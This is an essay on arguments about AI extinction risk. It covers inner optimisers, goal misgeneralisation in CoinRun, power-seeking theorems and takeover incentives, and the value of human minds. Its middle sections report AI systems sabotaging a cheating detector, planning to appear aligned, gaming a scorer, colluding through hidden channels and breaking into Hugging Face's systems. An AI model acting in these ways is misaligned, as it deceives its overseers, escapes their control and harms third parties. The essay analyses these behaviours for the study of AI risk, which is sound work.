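Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues gave this idea its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights for ones that lower the loss. Usually it finds a network that simply responds to its inputs. Hubinger and his colleagues argue that it could sometimes find a network that itself runs a search, comparing possible actions by some internal standard and choosing the one that scores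 best. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser (also known as an inner optimiser).

Navigation shows why training might favour a search. A table giving the best first turn for every journey between 1,000 towns needs 999,000 entries, one for each ordered pair of different towns. A program that searches a map needs the map and perhaps a page of code, and it still works after a road closes. If a network has limited room and must deal with many situations, a general search may be the easiest solution for gradient descent to find.

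A search program needs a goal. In a car's navigation system, the user types in the destination. In an inner optimiser, the goal is somewhere in the weights, and gradient descent put it there only because the resulting behaviour scored well in training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore split alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that captures what people want. Inner alignment means getting the inner optimiser to pursue that objective instead of something that coincided with it during training.

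They were describing a possibility and had no example from a real neural network. The quirks Wolfram described don't require an explicit inner search, and a network could also pursue an unintended goal without one. An inner search would make the network more flexible, because it could find new means to an end that training wasn't intended to give it.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in two essays in spring 2023 that evolution is a poor guide to what AI training will produce. His objection is that evolution selects genomes, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network itself. A genome doesn't contain a person's values. The human genome holds less than 800 megabytes of information, far too little to list the trillions of connections in a brain. It sets up a learning process and some circuits that provide rewards, and the brain learns the rest within one lifetime.

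Yudkowsky argued that evolution trained humans in one environment and that their goals went wrong in another. Pope replied that nobody living today grew up in the ancestral environment, and that modern people like ice cream because they ate it and their brains rewarded them for it. In his view, the AI equivalent would be a developer who rewards a model for something bad and then finds that the model wants it, which the developer could avoid by not rewarding it.

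Pope is right that evolution had much less control over human minds than developers have over a network's weights. Steven Byrnes, in a 2025 review of the debate, agreed that evolution was the wrong comparison but thought the worry still held without it. People developed science and technology with no outside teacher to correct them, and this gave them options nobody had faced before. An AI that learned in the same open-ended way would also reach situations its developers had never given it feedback on. Withholding reward for bad behaviour doesn't help in those situations, because the behaviour hasn't happened yet.

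Settling whether a trained network can acquire unintended goals requires an experiment rather than an argument about apes. In that experiment, gradient descent must act directly on a network, the reward must be correct, and the network must face a situation that it didn't meet in training.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues ran that experiment and published it at a machine-learning conference in 2022. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't just memorise a few of them. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

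They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward was not at fault, because it went to the coin and only to the coin. The trouble is that training judges an agent by its average reward over the N levels it plays:

J(agent) = (1/N) × [R(level 1) + R(level 2) + … + R(level N)]

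If the coin is always at the right-hand end, "go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same place on every level and earn the same J, so the reward favours neither. The agent learns whichever is easier for its network to learn, which was apparently "go right".

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only during training. They contrast it with ordinary failure, where the agent falls apart in a new situation. To tell them apart, they tested several kinds of behaviour in a small grid world and asked which of two explanations made each path more probable. One explanation was that the path came from an agent heading for some square. The other was a "device" that follows a fixed response in each position. In the table, a lower score means a better explanation:

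| What happens in the new situation | Score as an agent | Score as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 |
| Gets stuck after starting somewhere new | 72 | 69 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

The path to the old location looks almost as purposeful as the path to the right one. By this measure, reaching the old location is a real goal in the thin behavioural sense, though the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in anything much larger than a grid.

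In another game, an agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. A different agent learned to find a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. People might disagree about whether this was a mistake, since nobody had told the agent whether colour or shape mattered.

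In a third game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen. Of the games, this one is closest to the contraception story, because the agent had come to pursue a means for its own sake.

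CoinRun counts against the most reassuring version of Pope's argument, because the agent skipped coins even though nobody had ever rewarded it for doing so. But the agent did far better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned on the original levels, kept learning on the altered ones without reward information, and ended up going for the coin.

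The easy fixes all depend on knowing, or at least suspecting, which things the network has confused. The researchers could vary the coin's position because they had tied it to the right-hand end themselves. When a system learns from a large part of everything people have written, nobody has a list of the things that happened to go together. Some may be impossible to separate in training. For example, "people approve of what I did" and "people approve of what they believe I did" differ only when the system successfully deceives someone, and then the trainers don't know that it has happened.

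The CoinRun experiment provides little evidence about inner optimisers. The agents were small networks, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate an inner search. One of their tests makes it doubtful that the CoinRun agent had a single goal. It was trained using an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is coming, and the two had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases and kept going right, away from the area where the critic's estimates were highest.

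### When cheating spreads

In CoinRun the reward was right and the agent scored badly on it. In reward hacking, the opposite problem, a system gets a high score through a loophole without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, it might make a program pass its tests without making it work. Developers have often seen this, and on its own it is mostly a nuisance, but in November 2025 researchers at Anthropic published evidence that it can lead to worse problems.

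In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew had loopholes. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point, it began to misbehave on tests in quite different ways, for which nobody had rewarded it. When they asked it to work on a program meant to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the program 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning in about half the cases included plans to appear more aligned than it was.

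This is more worrying than a character who runs past a coin. The training tasks involved no such program, so the sabotage was not a habit left over from training. The model seems to have learned something more general from cheating, perhaps that it was the kind of system that cheats.

One of the remedies supports that reading. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated nearly all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward and most of the actions were the same, but the instruction changed what those actions meant in context. Yudkowsky's picture, in which selection for an outcome leaves a system with drives that correlate with the outcome, doesn't predict this result in any detail. The result isn't very reassuring either, since it means that a line of text nobody thought important can have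 a large effect on what a model turns into.

An obvious weakness of the study is that the researchers set out to produce the effect. They supplied the documents about cheating and picked tasks with known loopholes. The study shows that training similar to real training can turn narrow cheating into broader misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how often that happens by accident.

### The agents that wanted to know how they were scored

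In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and all three spent six days at OpenAI going through the records.

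Many of the agents had a task they couldn't do. The test's makers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into by the required route, and the instructions said that no other route would count. The agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got their answer, so they started looking for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack grew out of this effort. It seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, more than at stealing the answers.

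This resembles CoinRun. Doing the task as instructed corresponds to the coin, and getting a passing score corresponds to reaching the end of the level. On an ordinary task the two go together. The impossible tasks were like levels without a coin, and many of the agents still pursued a passing score. They were far more resourceful than a video-game character, and according to the investigators, they joined in the attack even though they recognised that it was out of bounds and unethical.

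That explanation may be too simple. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own task, so that others could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that, although recruiters often picked volunteers with little left to lose. Agents also gave each other assignments, which the recipients may have treated as instructions. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases. The attack may therefore have come from several habits at once, including persistence in trying to pass the test and a readiness to help other agents.

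The evidence about motive is also indirect. It comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, and there was so much of this that the investigators had to have other AI agents read most of it. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about and may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

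### How long such a goal would last

For an unintended goal to lead to extinction, it has to last. In Yudkowsky's argument, the system keeps its goal long enough to work around the people who would change it. Hubinger and colleagues set out three conditions under which an inner optimiser would have reason to hide its goal during training and act on it later. It must care about what happens after the next adjustment to its weights, understand that training is selecting it for something and have some idea what, and expect the threat of adjustment to end at some point.

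The CoinRun agent met none of these conditions. It did not know it was in training, and training on a few different levels was enough to change its goal. Anthropic's model came closer, because some of its private reasoning was about what its overseers would think of it. Ordinary safety training on chatbot-style questions then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks where it acted on its own. A hidden goal may have survived the safety training. Alternatively, the model may have learned to behave well only in conversation because the safety training didn't cover the longer tasks, which would be goal misgeneralisation again, without any plan to hide anything.

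The agents in July kept at their project for days and got past one obstacle after another, so they clearly wanted something in the behavioural sense. It is less clear whether they would still have wanted it a week later, because each was working on a task that gave it a reason to care about the scorer, and the activity dropped sharply as their runs ended. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May, which suggests that at least the communication was not limited to July.

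Finding the cause would require examining the model's training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced such behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. A simpler experiment would also help: give the same model a long task that it can do honestly, show it some information about how someone will score its work, and see whether it leaves the task to look for more. If it does so only when it is stuck, the interest in scoring is a bad way of dealing with impossible tasks, and developers might train it away much as they did with the coin. If it does so even when honest work would succeed, and continues after more training, the model has a goal of its own that it brings to whatever task it gets.

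## Mollusc shells: whether an arbitrary goal is dangerous

If training does leave an AI with a goal nobody chose, that goal could be almost anything, so Wolfram asked why it should be deadly. Going by Machine Learning Street Talk's chapter list, he and Yudkowsky spent much of the last 90 minutes on this question.

A listener writing on LessWrong described the dispute in terms of goal space, the set of all goals an AI system could have. Wolfram's intuition seemed to be that goal space is like the set of all possible mollusc shells, where each shell finds some place in its environment. Yudkowsky wanted him to consider how dangerous each part of goal space becomes when something very capable pursues the goals in it. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all of it is deadly, because almost any goal, pursued well enough, leaves no room for people. By the listener's account, Wolfram got close to the question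 but never came to share Yudkowsky's intuition.

The shell example comes from Wolfram's own research, so we can check whether nature fills the range of possible forms and, if it does, whether that is a reason to worry less about arbitrary goals.

### How full the range of shells is

A mollusc enlarges its shell by adding material around the opening. As Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, explains, the shell grows in a spiral if the animal adds material faster on one side than on the other, and small changes in these rates can alter the overall shape a lot. In his model, the centre of the opening follows the curve

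aᵗ × (cos t, sin t, b)

where t is the total angle the shell has turned through, in radians, a sets how fast the shell grows, and b sets how far the opening moves along the axis. One full turn multiplies the shell's size by a^(2π). Wolfram's pictures use values of a from 1.05 to 1.65, so the slowest-growing shell gets about 1.4 times bigger with each turn and the fastest about 23 times. Three more numbers set the size, elongation and tilt of the opening.

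Wolfram drew shells for a range of values of each number and reported that "essentially all" of the forms occur in some mollusc. He thought a simple growth rule was enough to explain the variety, though he wrote that anyone who saw a single shell might think a long process of natural selection had carefully crafted it.

The palaeontologist David Raup had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1966. His paper *Geometric analysis of shell coiling; general problems* described a coiled shell with three numbers: how much the spiral widens with each turn, how far the opening lies from the axis, and how fast it moves along the axis. He used computers to draw forms that are possible in theory but do not occur in nature, and found that real species are not scattered at random among the possibilities. According to *Optimal designs of mollusk shells from bivalves to snails* (Okabe and Yoshimura,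 2017), he found that most species in four large groups of animals lie in four separate regions, which together make up a relatively small part of the space of possible shells. Raup later measured 405 species of ammonoids, an extinct group with coiled shells, and other researchers added 597 more, but large parts of the space stayed empty.

This matters for Wolfram's comparison because a full space and a mostly empty one suggest different evolutionary histories. Solé notes in *Morphospaces, the Possible, and the Actual* that if evolution could explore every form freely for millions of years, you would expect it to have filled the space more or less evenly. Clusters suggest that something prevents shells from taking the forms in between.

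In a note to his book, Wolfram suggests that people came to believe in tight limits on shell shape perhaps because Raup had considered only specific classes of mollusc. He strongly suspects that no such limits apply to molluscs as a whole, but his own evidence is rather thin. His large array comparing computed shells with real ones varies only two of the five numbers. Ten settings for each number would give 100,000 combinations, of which such an array would cover 100. Finding one real shell for each picture also doesn't show whether a form is common or very rare.

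Some of the disagreement is about how to measure the space. Suppose you plot shells by how many times bigger they get with each turn, on an axis from 1 to 1,000, and every real shell lies between 1 and 10. On an ordinary scale, real shells fill less than 1 per cent of the axis. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same length, they fill a third of it. Gerber (2017), in *The geometry of morphospaces*, argues more generally that Raup's space has no natural measure of distance, so the spread and spacing of species within it may not mean much. Tursch (1997) had already questioned evolutionary explanations of the pattern, and added that Raup's model works only for strictly conical spirals. Whether the space is "nearly full" or "mostly empty" therefore depends partly on the chosen measure, and the same problem arises when people count goals.

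Wolfram disagrees less with Raup's followers about why some shell forms are missing. He accepts that some are missing because they would leave little useful room for the animal, and says that shells whose turns do not touch are less common than others, perhaps because they are less rigid. Okabe and Yoshimura explain much more of the pattern by economy, calculating which shape encloses the most space for a given amount of shell material. The best shape is an impossibly tight coil if the shell thickens exactly in proportion to its size, but a realistic shape if it thickens more slowly. As the rate of thickening falls, the best shape changes from a tall snail spire to a flat spiral and then to something like a clam.

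### Shells are a poor guide to goals

Even if Wolfram is entirely right about shells, that doesn't necessarily support his view of AI. If nature fills the whole range of possibilities, that includes the dangerous ones. He cites the cone shell, and some cone snails have venom that has killed people. Cone snails don't threaten humanity, because they are slow sea animals that can't do much besides hunt their prey.

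Every mollusc lives under limits like that. Predators eat it, food runs out, and it can't study those limits to find a way around them. Many forms can share a shore because none of them can take it over. Yudkowsky's claim is about the goals of something that could. Shells show how many forms a simple process can produce, but a snail with an odd shell leaves the rest of the sea much as it was, while pursuing an odd goal may involve changing everything within reach.

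Humans are a species that has escaped most of its limits. Some people wanted wheat, others cattle, timber or cities. These goals have little in common, but each gave people a reason to clear forests, and many of the animals living there died without anyone wishing them harm. Wolfram could answer that people have also left some forests standing and have lately begun to protect them. But many people care about forests and wildlife to some extent, and a randomly chosen goal would not normally include caring about people.

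### Three claims about goals and power

Arguments about goal space usually combine three separate claims:

- Most possible goals give a capable system a reason to gain power, meaning things like survival, resources and control.
- Training will produce systems with goals of that kind.
- Those systems will pursue power hard enough to kill everyone.

You can believe that most possible goals would give a system reason to seek power and still doubt that training produces such a goal, or that a system with one would go as far as killing people. Listeners often treated these claims as one. In the LessWrong discussion, one person accepted that goals make it useful to survive and gather resources, but did not know what makes anything useful "go that hard".

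According to the listener, Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussed whether an arbitrary goal is lethal on average. That question combines the claim about possible goals with the claim about killing and leaves out training. They did discuss training when Wolfram granted that an AI would probably have at least one unintended subgoal. But an unintended goal may give the system little reason to seek power, so he had not conceded that training produces power-seeking systems.

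### Why different goals call for the same means

The standard argument about possible goals is older than the systems in the dispute. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) starts with a robot built only to play chess. Omohundro argues that unless its designers take special care, it will resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do so even if it didn't value survival for its own sake, because it can't win chess games when it is off, and more computing power helps it win more of them. He uses "drives" for tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

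Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the idea its usual name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five:

- survival, because an agent that still exists can usually do more for its goal
- keeping its present goal, because a future self with another goal would stop working on this one
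- greater intelligence
- better technology
- more resources

Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is true, high intelligence doesn't guarantee that an AI would work out what is good and then want it. But the thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it doesn't show that a bad one is likely.

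Listeners on LessWrong tested the argument on one of Yudkowsky's standard examples, an AI that has to copy a strawberry at the cellular level. One person asked why most ways of doing this well would destroy the planet. Another replied that the job might need decades of new technology and a nuclear war would ruin it, so the AI has a reason to prevent one. The first person suggested that disabling the weapons would be easier than taking over the world. The other answered that governments would repair them, build more from their stocks of uranium, or mine new uranium. To reliably prevent nuclear war, the AI would have to guard the weapons and uranium by force or persuade every nuclear power to disarm for good, and anything that could do either could probably take over the world.

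This is a small example of instrumental convergence, in which a harmless goal leads by sensible steps to a demand for control. But the demand comes largely from the word "reliably". An AI that needed only a decent chance of making the strawberry could accept the risk of war, as every human laboratory does.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small example shows most of the idea. A machine stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, A. The right branch leads to a junction, from which the machine can go on to end state B, C or D. The machine stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and its goal assigns a value to each one.

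A machine that acts perfectly on its goal goes left only if A is worth the most. If each end state is equally likely to be the best, the chance of this is one quarter. For the other three quarters of goals, the machine goes right, because that branch leads to three end states instead of one.

You don't need to assume probabilities. Four different values, say 4, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest value, 4, lands on A in 6 of them and on the right branch in the other 18. The same holds for any four different values, so the result doesn't depend on what the machine cares about, as long as you count every shuffled version of each goal.

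In the paper, power means roughly how well an agent could do from its current state, averaged over many goals. Suppose each end state is worth a random number between 0 and 1. A machine that has gone left gets 0.5 on average. A machine at the junction can choose the best of three end states and gets 0.75 on average. So most goals favour the branch with more power.

The general theorem covers environments with suitable symmetries and agents that care enough about the distant future. If one choice leads to a set of long-term outcomes, and a second leads to a copy of that set plus some more, then for any assignment of rewards, at least half of its shuffled versions make the second choice at least as good as the first. One of the paper's examples is the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost eats the player, the game stops in one state, whereas a player who survives can still reach many others, so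 most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts. Omohundro's chess robot is in the same position, with an engineer at the off switch in place of the ghost.

### What the theorem leaves open

The count depends on how you divide up the end states, which is the shell problem again. Suppose A means "switched off", and you count being switched off on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday as separate end states. Now each branch has three end states, and only half of all goals favour the one where the AI stays on. A defender can fairly answer that some divisions are more sensible than others, and that a world with a working AI really does have more possible futures than one where the AI is off. But that is a claim about the world that doesn't follow from the theorem.

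The preference for the right branch also depends on what goals are about. If A has three buttons that do nothing, and goals concern the whole series of actions as well as where the machine ends up, then pressing each button counts as a separate ending. The left branch then has three endings too, and the preference disappears. Turner made this point himself in a later post. The goal "do what the person in front of you asks, in the way they would approve of" is partly about actions, so goals of this sort are less strange than they sound.

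The theorem is also about optimal policies, meaning perfect ways of pursuing a goal, and training doesn't produce perfect agents. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that imperfect decision-makers have a similar tendency if changing their goals can redirect them from one outcome to another. Turner nevertheless became one of the sharpest critics of how people used his work. He wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop misleading people into thinking they can learn much from optimal policies about what trained systems will do.

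The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the claim about possible goals using ordinary decision theory. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he imagines picking an AI's basic desires at random and works out which choices it would make if it were rational. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more options later. He finds no bias towards anything else on Bostrom's list, and concludes that these three biases offer at best weak support for expecting catastrophe.

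Instrumental reasoning could bias an AI towards a deadly plan and still leave that plan unlikely. Suppose an AI picks one of 1,000 plans, only one of which would wipe out humanity, and instrumental reasoning makes that plan twice as likely as each of the others. Its chance rises from 0.1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Concluding that "almost any goal is deadly" requires the much stronger claim that most good plans for most goals contain the deadly step.

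Someone on Yudkowsky's side could reply that Gallow has conceded the important part. Money, computers and control over people are useful because they give you more choices later, so a bias towards later choices is close to what others mean by seeking power. A deadly step might also appear in many plans, as gathering resources does. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on facts about the actual world that don't follow from choosing desires at random. You would have to show that taking power from people makes a large difference to most goals, and that the AI could do it.

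### From possible goals to trained ones

Even a proof that 99 per cent of possible goals favour power would not show that a trained AI has a 99 per cent chance of having such a goal, because training does not pick goals at random. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make this objection in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They mainly dispute the argument that a trained AI will probably be a schemer, meaning a system that behaves well in training in order to pursue its own goals later. That argument assumes that many more goals lead to scheming than match what the developers want.

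Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network has been trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs and must label 1,000 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label the new photographs, all consistent with its training data, and only one is entirely right. If all of them were equally likely, the network would get about half of the photographs right on average, no better than guessing. Trained networks do far better than that, so it was a mistake to treat every possibility as equally likely. Belrose and Pope think that people make the same mistake with goals.

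Evan Hubinger answered that they should have counted settings of a network's weights, because gradient descent chooses among those. Many more settings produce a simple pattern than produce any particular messy one, so on this count you should expect networks to generalise well. You can still ask whether more of the settings that do well in training produce schemers than non-schemers.

His reply saves the method but makes it much harder to use. Nobody knows how to count the weight settings of a large network that correspond to a given goal, or even how to tell which settings do. The CoinRun agent learned to go right because that was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin, and counting possible goals would not have predicted this. So Belrose and Pope seem right that counting goals provides very weak evidence about trained systems. Their title slightly overstates what they establish,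 because the failure of an argument that training will go wrong doesn't show that it will go well.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to connect the counting theorem to training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They start from the set of goals that fit all the rewards an agent received. Within this set, the values of states the agent never visited can still vary. If the agent later faces a new choice between shutting down and carrying on, and carrying on leads to many unvisited states, the same shuffling argument applies to those states, so most goals in the set favour carrying on.

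This argument is better than one about all possible goals because it includes the effects of training. But it assumes that training does not strongly favour particular goals within this set, and Belrose and Pope's photographs are a reason to doubt such assumptions. Training on thousands of tasks in which the agent stops when asked might well teach it to stop in new situations.

### Hard enough to kill

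The philosopher David Thorstad focuses mainly on the last step. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems do not establish what people want them to. An agent can prefer more options without doing anything that would disempower humanity. Money makes most people's goals easier to reach, and most people would like more of it, but very few rob banks. To make the case for catastrophe, you have to show that AI systems would seek power on an enormous scale and at people's expense.

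Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had offered one reason to expect this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). In their model, the universe consists of regions with resources, and an agent can move resources between regions. The agent cares what happens in some regions and is indifferent to the rest. It will normally still take resources from the regions it is indifferent to, provided it gains more than it uses up in taking them. If people live in one of those regions, their survival depends on how much the agent would use up in taking their resources.

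The strength of an AI's goal affects whether a takeover is worth the risk. Suppose an AI would control 1 per cent of all resources if it lived peacefully alongside people. A successful takeover would give it everything, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. The better choice depends on the chance of success, how much the extra resources would help its goal, and how likely people are to switch it off or change its goal if it stays peaceful. The table gives the chance of success above which a takeover is the better choice.

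| How resources help the goal | People certain to leave it alone | 20% chance that people stop it |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 1% | 0.8% |
| In proportion to the square root of the amount | 10% | 8% |
| 1% is enough, and more adds nothing | No chance is high enough | 80% |

An AI whose goal benefits from every additional resource would attempt a takeover with about a one in a hundred chance of success. An AI with a modest goal would have no reason to attack if it could rely on people to leave it alone. But if it expects them to interfere, even a modest goal favours a takeover once success is likely enough. The danger therefore depends on the size of the goal, whether the system cares about finishing the job itself, and whether it objects to people stopping it.

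Wolfram's own ideas give some reason to expect goals for which more resources would always be useful. In his 2023 essay, he argued that because of computational irreducibility, there will always be more computations to do, however much people automate or discover. He was writing about whether machines would leave people with nothing to do, but the argument also applies to an AI that wanted to find out the results of computations. It would never finish, so it would always have a use for another computer.

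The table depends on the large assumption that the AI cares only about its goal. If it also cared somewhat about keeping people alive, a takeover might still be tempting, but killing everyone would count as a loss. A little concern could be enough for the AI to spare people if doing so took few resources. The table also treats the chance of success as known, but a plan to take over the world would involve many things that no AI could foresee. A cautious system might wait a long time before trusting its own estimate.

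Christian Tarsney's *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) comes closest to settling the dispute fairly. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it predicts much in ordinary cases. Often you can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give until you know what the agent wants. One job may bring more money, for example, and another more influential friends. He argues that instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that can have all the money and all the friends doesn't have to choose between them.

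This supports Yudkowsky's worry about systems far more capable than people more than it supports worries about weaker systems, such as a slightly pushy office assistant. It also depends heavily on whether any one system could get that far ahead. Wolfram expects an ecosystem of many AIs, in which none comes close to absolute power. If he is right, each would have weaker reasons to attempt a takeover, although people might still be displaced while the machines competed.

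## A world of machines without people: whether extinction would matter

Yudkowsky's argument ends with the claim that everyone's death would be terrible whatever the machines went on to do. Someone who doubts this claim could accept all his predictions and still see no reason to stop building AI. Wolfram and Yudkowsky spent much of the first hour on species succession and the worth of human minds. These subjects bear directly on Yudkowsky's final claim, though *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* calls much of the earlier conversation tangential.

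### Brains and turbulent water

The value of human minds is an awkward subject for Wolfram because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which a brain and a turbulent stream are equally sophisticated as computations. Mathematicians have proved something similar for an ideal fluid with no internal friction. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2021), Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda and colleagues describe a flow in which the path of a single drop can carry out any computation, with the drop's starting point as the program. They had to design the space around the fluid to make this work, so the proof doesn't cover ordinary streams. But suppose Wolfram is right about those too. You could then argue as follows:

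1. People matter because the computation in their brains is so sophisticated.
2. The computation in a turbulent stream is just as sophisticated.
3. A turbulent stream therefore matters as much as a person.

Hardly anyone will accept the conclusion, and those who reject it but keep the second premise have to give up the first. Wolfram's principle would then show that sophistication isn't what makes people matter. Showing that nothing makes people matter would require a further premise, that only sophistication could give anything worth, and no theorem about computation supports that.

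A better first premise would be that people matter because of what their brains compute. A laptop is equally sophisticated as a computer whether it holds your family photographs or random noise, but you would still be upset if someone replaced the photographs with noise. Your brain produces memories, plans and sometimes pain, and as far as anyone knows, the stream produces none of these.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a problem with this reply. In any system that passes through a series of different states, such as a stream, we could label the first state "hungry", the second "thinks of bread" and the third "walks to the kitchen". Under that labelling, the stream has run a small part of a human mind. With enough labels it could run a whole mind, and then it would make little sense to say that brains and streams compute different things.

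David Chalmers answered in 1996 that the labels fit only the events that happened. A hungry person who finds no bread will look for something else, but the labels don't determine what the stream would have done if there had been no bread. To run a mind, a system must also be one that would have responded in the right way if events had been different. This is much the same test that separated the route finder from the trickle of water.

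Many people would say that the important difference is consciousness, but Andreas Mogensen, a moral philosopher at Oxford, isn't sure. In an interview recorded in December 2025 and published by Qureshi and Wiblin, he argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration, so AIs might deserve some without being conscious. If he is right, you can't dismiss a world of machines as worthless just because nobody in it feels anything. But the worth of the machines wouldn't cancel the worth of the people they had killed.

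### One species after another

The economist Robin Hanson is more relaxed than Yudkowsky about AIs taking over from humans. In Info-Tech's interview with him, he predicts that AIs will eventually be more capable than everyone else and will run the world, with the rest at their mercy. He considers this prediction robust because it has happened before, when foragers replaced other primates, farmers replaced foragers, and industrialists replaced farmers. Elsewhere he has suggested that we think of AIs as a kind of descendant and pointed out that our biological descendants may also end up with values we would hate.

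We may be able to infer from this history who will be in charge, but not whether we should be pleased about it. The history also combines quite different events. Many of the first industrial workers were farmers' children who had moved to town. According to studies of ancient DNA, the first farmers in most of Europe descended largely from Anatolian migrants, and they mostly displaced the local foragers. Even so, much of what the foragers had valued survived, because the newcomers were human too and also loved their children, got bored and told stories.

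AIs could replace humanity without anyone being killed. People might choose to have fewer children over several centuries, until only their AIs are left. Or a virus might kill everyone alive today, and the same AIs would carry on. Someone could see no loss in the first case and still object to the second, because more than eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. Yudkowsky predicts something much more like the second, so he can object to it without proving that the successors would be worthless.

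Mogensen examines some serious arguments that extinction could be a good thing, and concludes that we should stay committed to humanity's survival without dismissing them. In a well-known example, *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar argues that the absence of suffering is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. It follows that creating a person always does that person some harm. Benatar infers that people should stop having children, not that anyone should kill existing people. His argument is about suffering, so whether Wolfram is right about computation doesn't affect it.

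### "What is bad" and whose physics

In *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, the writer remembers Yudkowsky saying things like "AI will do bad things" and Wolfram asking what "bad" really is. The writer had the impression that Yudkowsky wanted Wolfram to agree that everyone dying is bad from our point of view, so that they could work out whether it would happen, and was frustrated that he couldn't get Wolfram to agree. A commenter recalled Yudkowsky complaining towards the end that he was reporting a forest fire and Wolfram wanted to define "fire" first.

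People can have a reason to stay alive even if Wolfram is right, as he may well be, that physics contains no standard of good and bad. When a patient and an infection can't both flourish, a doctor prescribes an antibiotic, even though no law of nature ranks the patient above the bacteria. The LessWrong writer similarly says it would have been legitimate to drop the disinterested view and start from the fact that we don't want to die.

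Definitions do matter in some cases. The commenter who remembered the forest fire accepted that one might need to say what "human" will mean in 2070. If people gradually replaced parts of their brains with electronics, it could be hard to say whether humanity had died out or only changed, though there would be no such doubt if a virus killed everybody.

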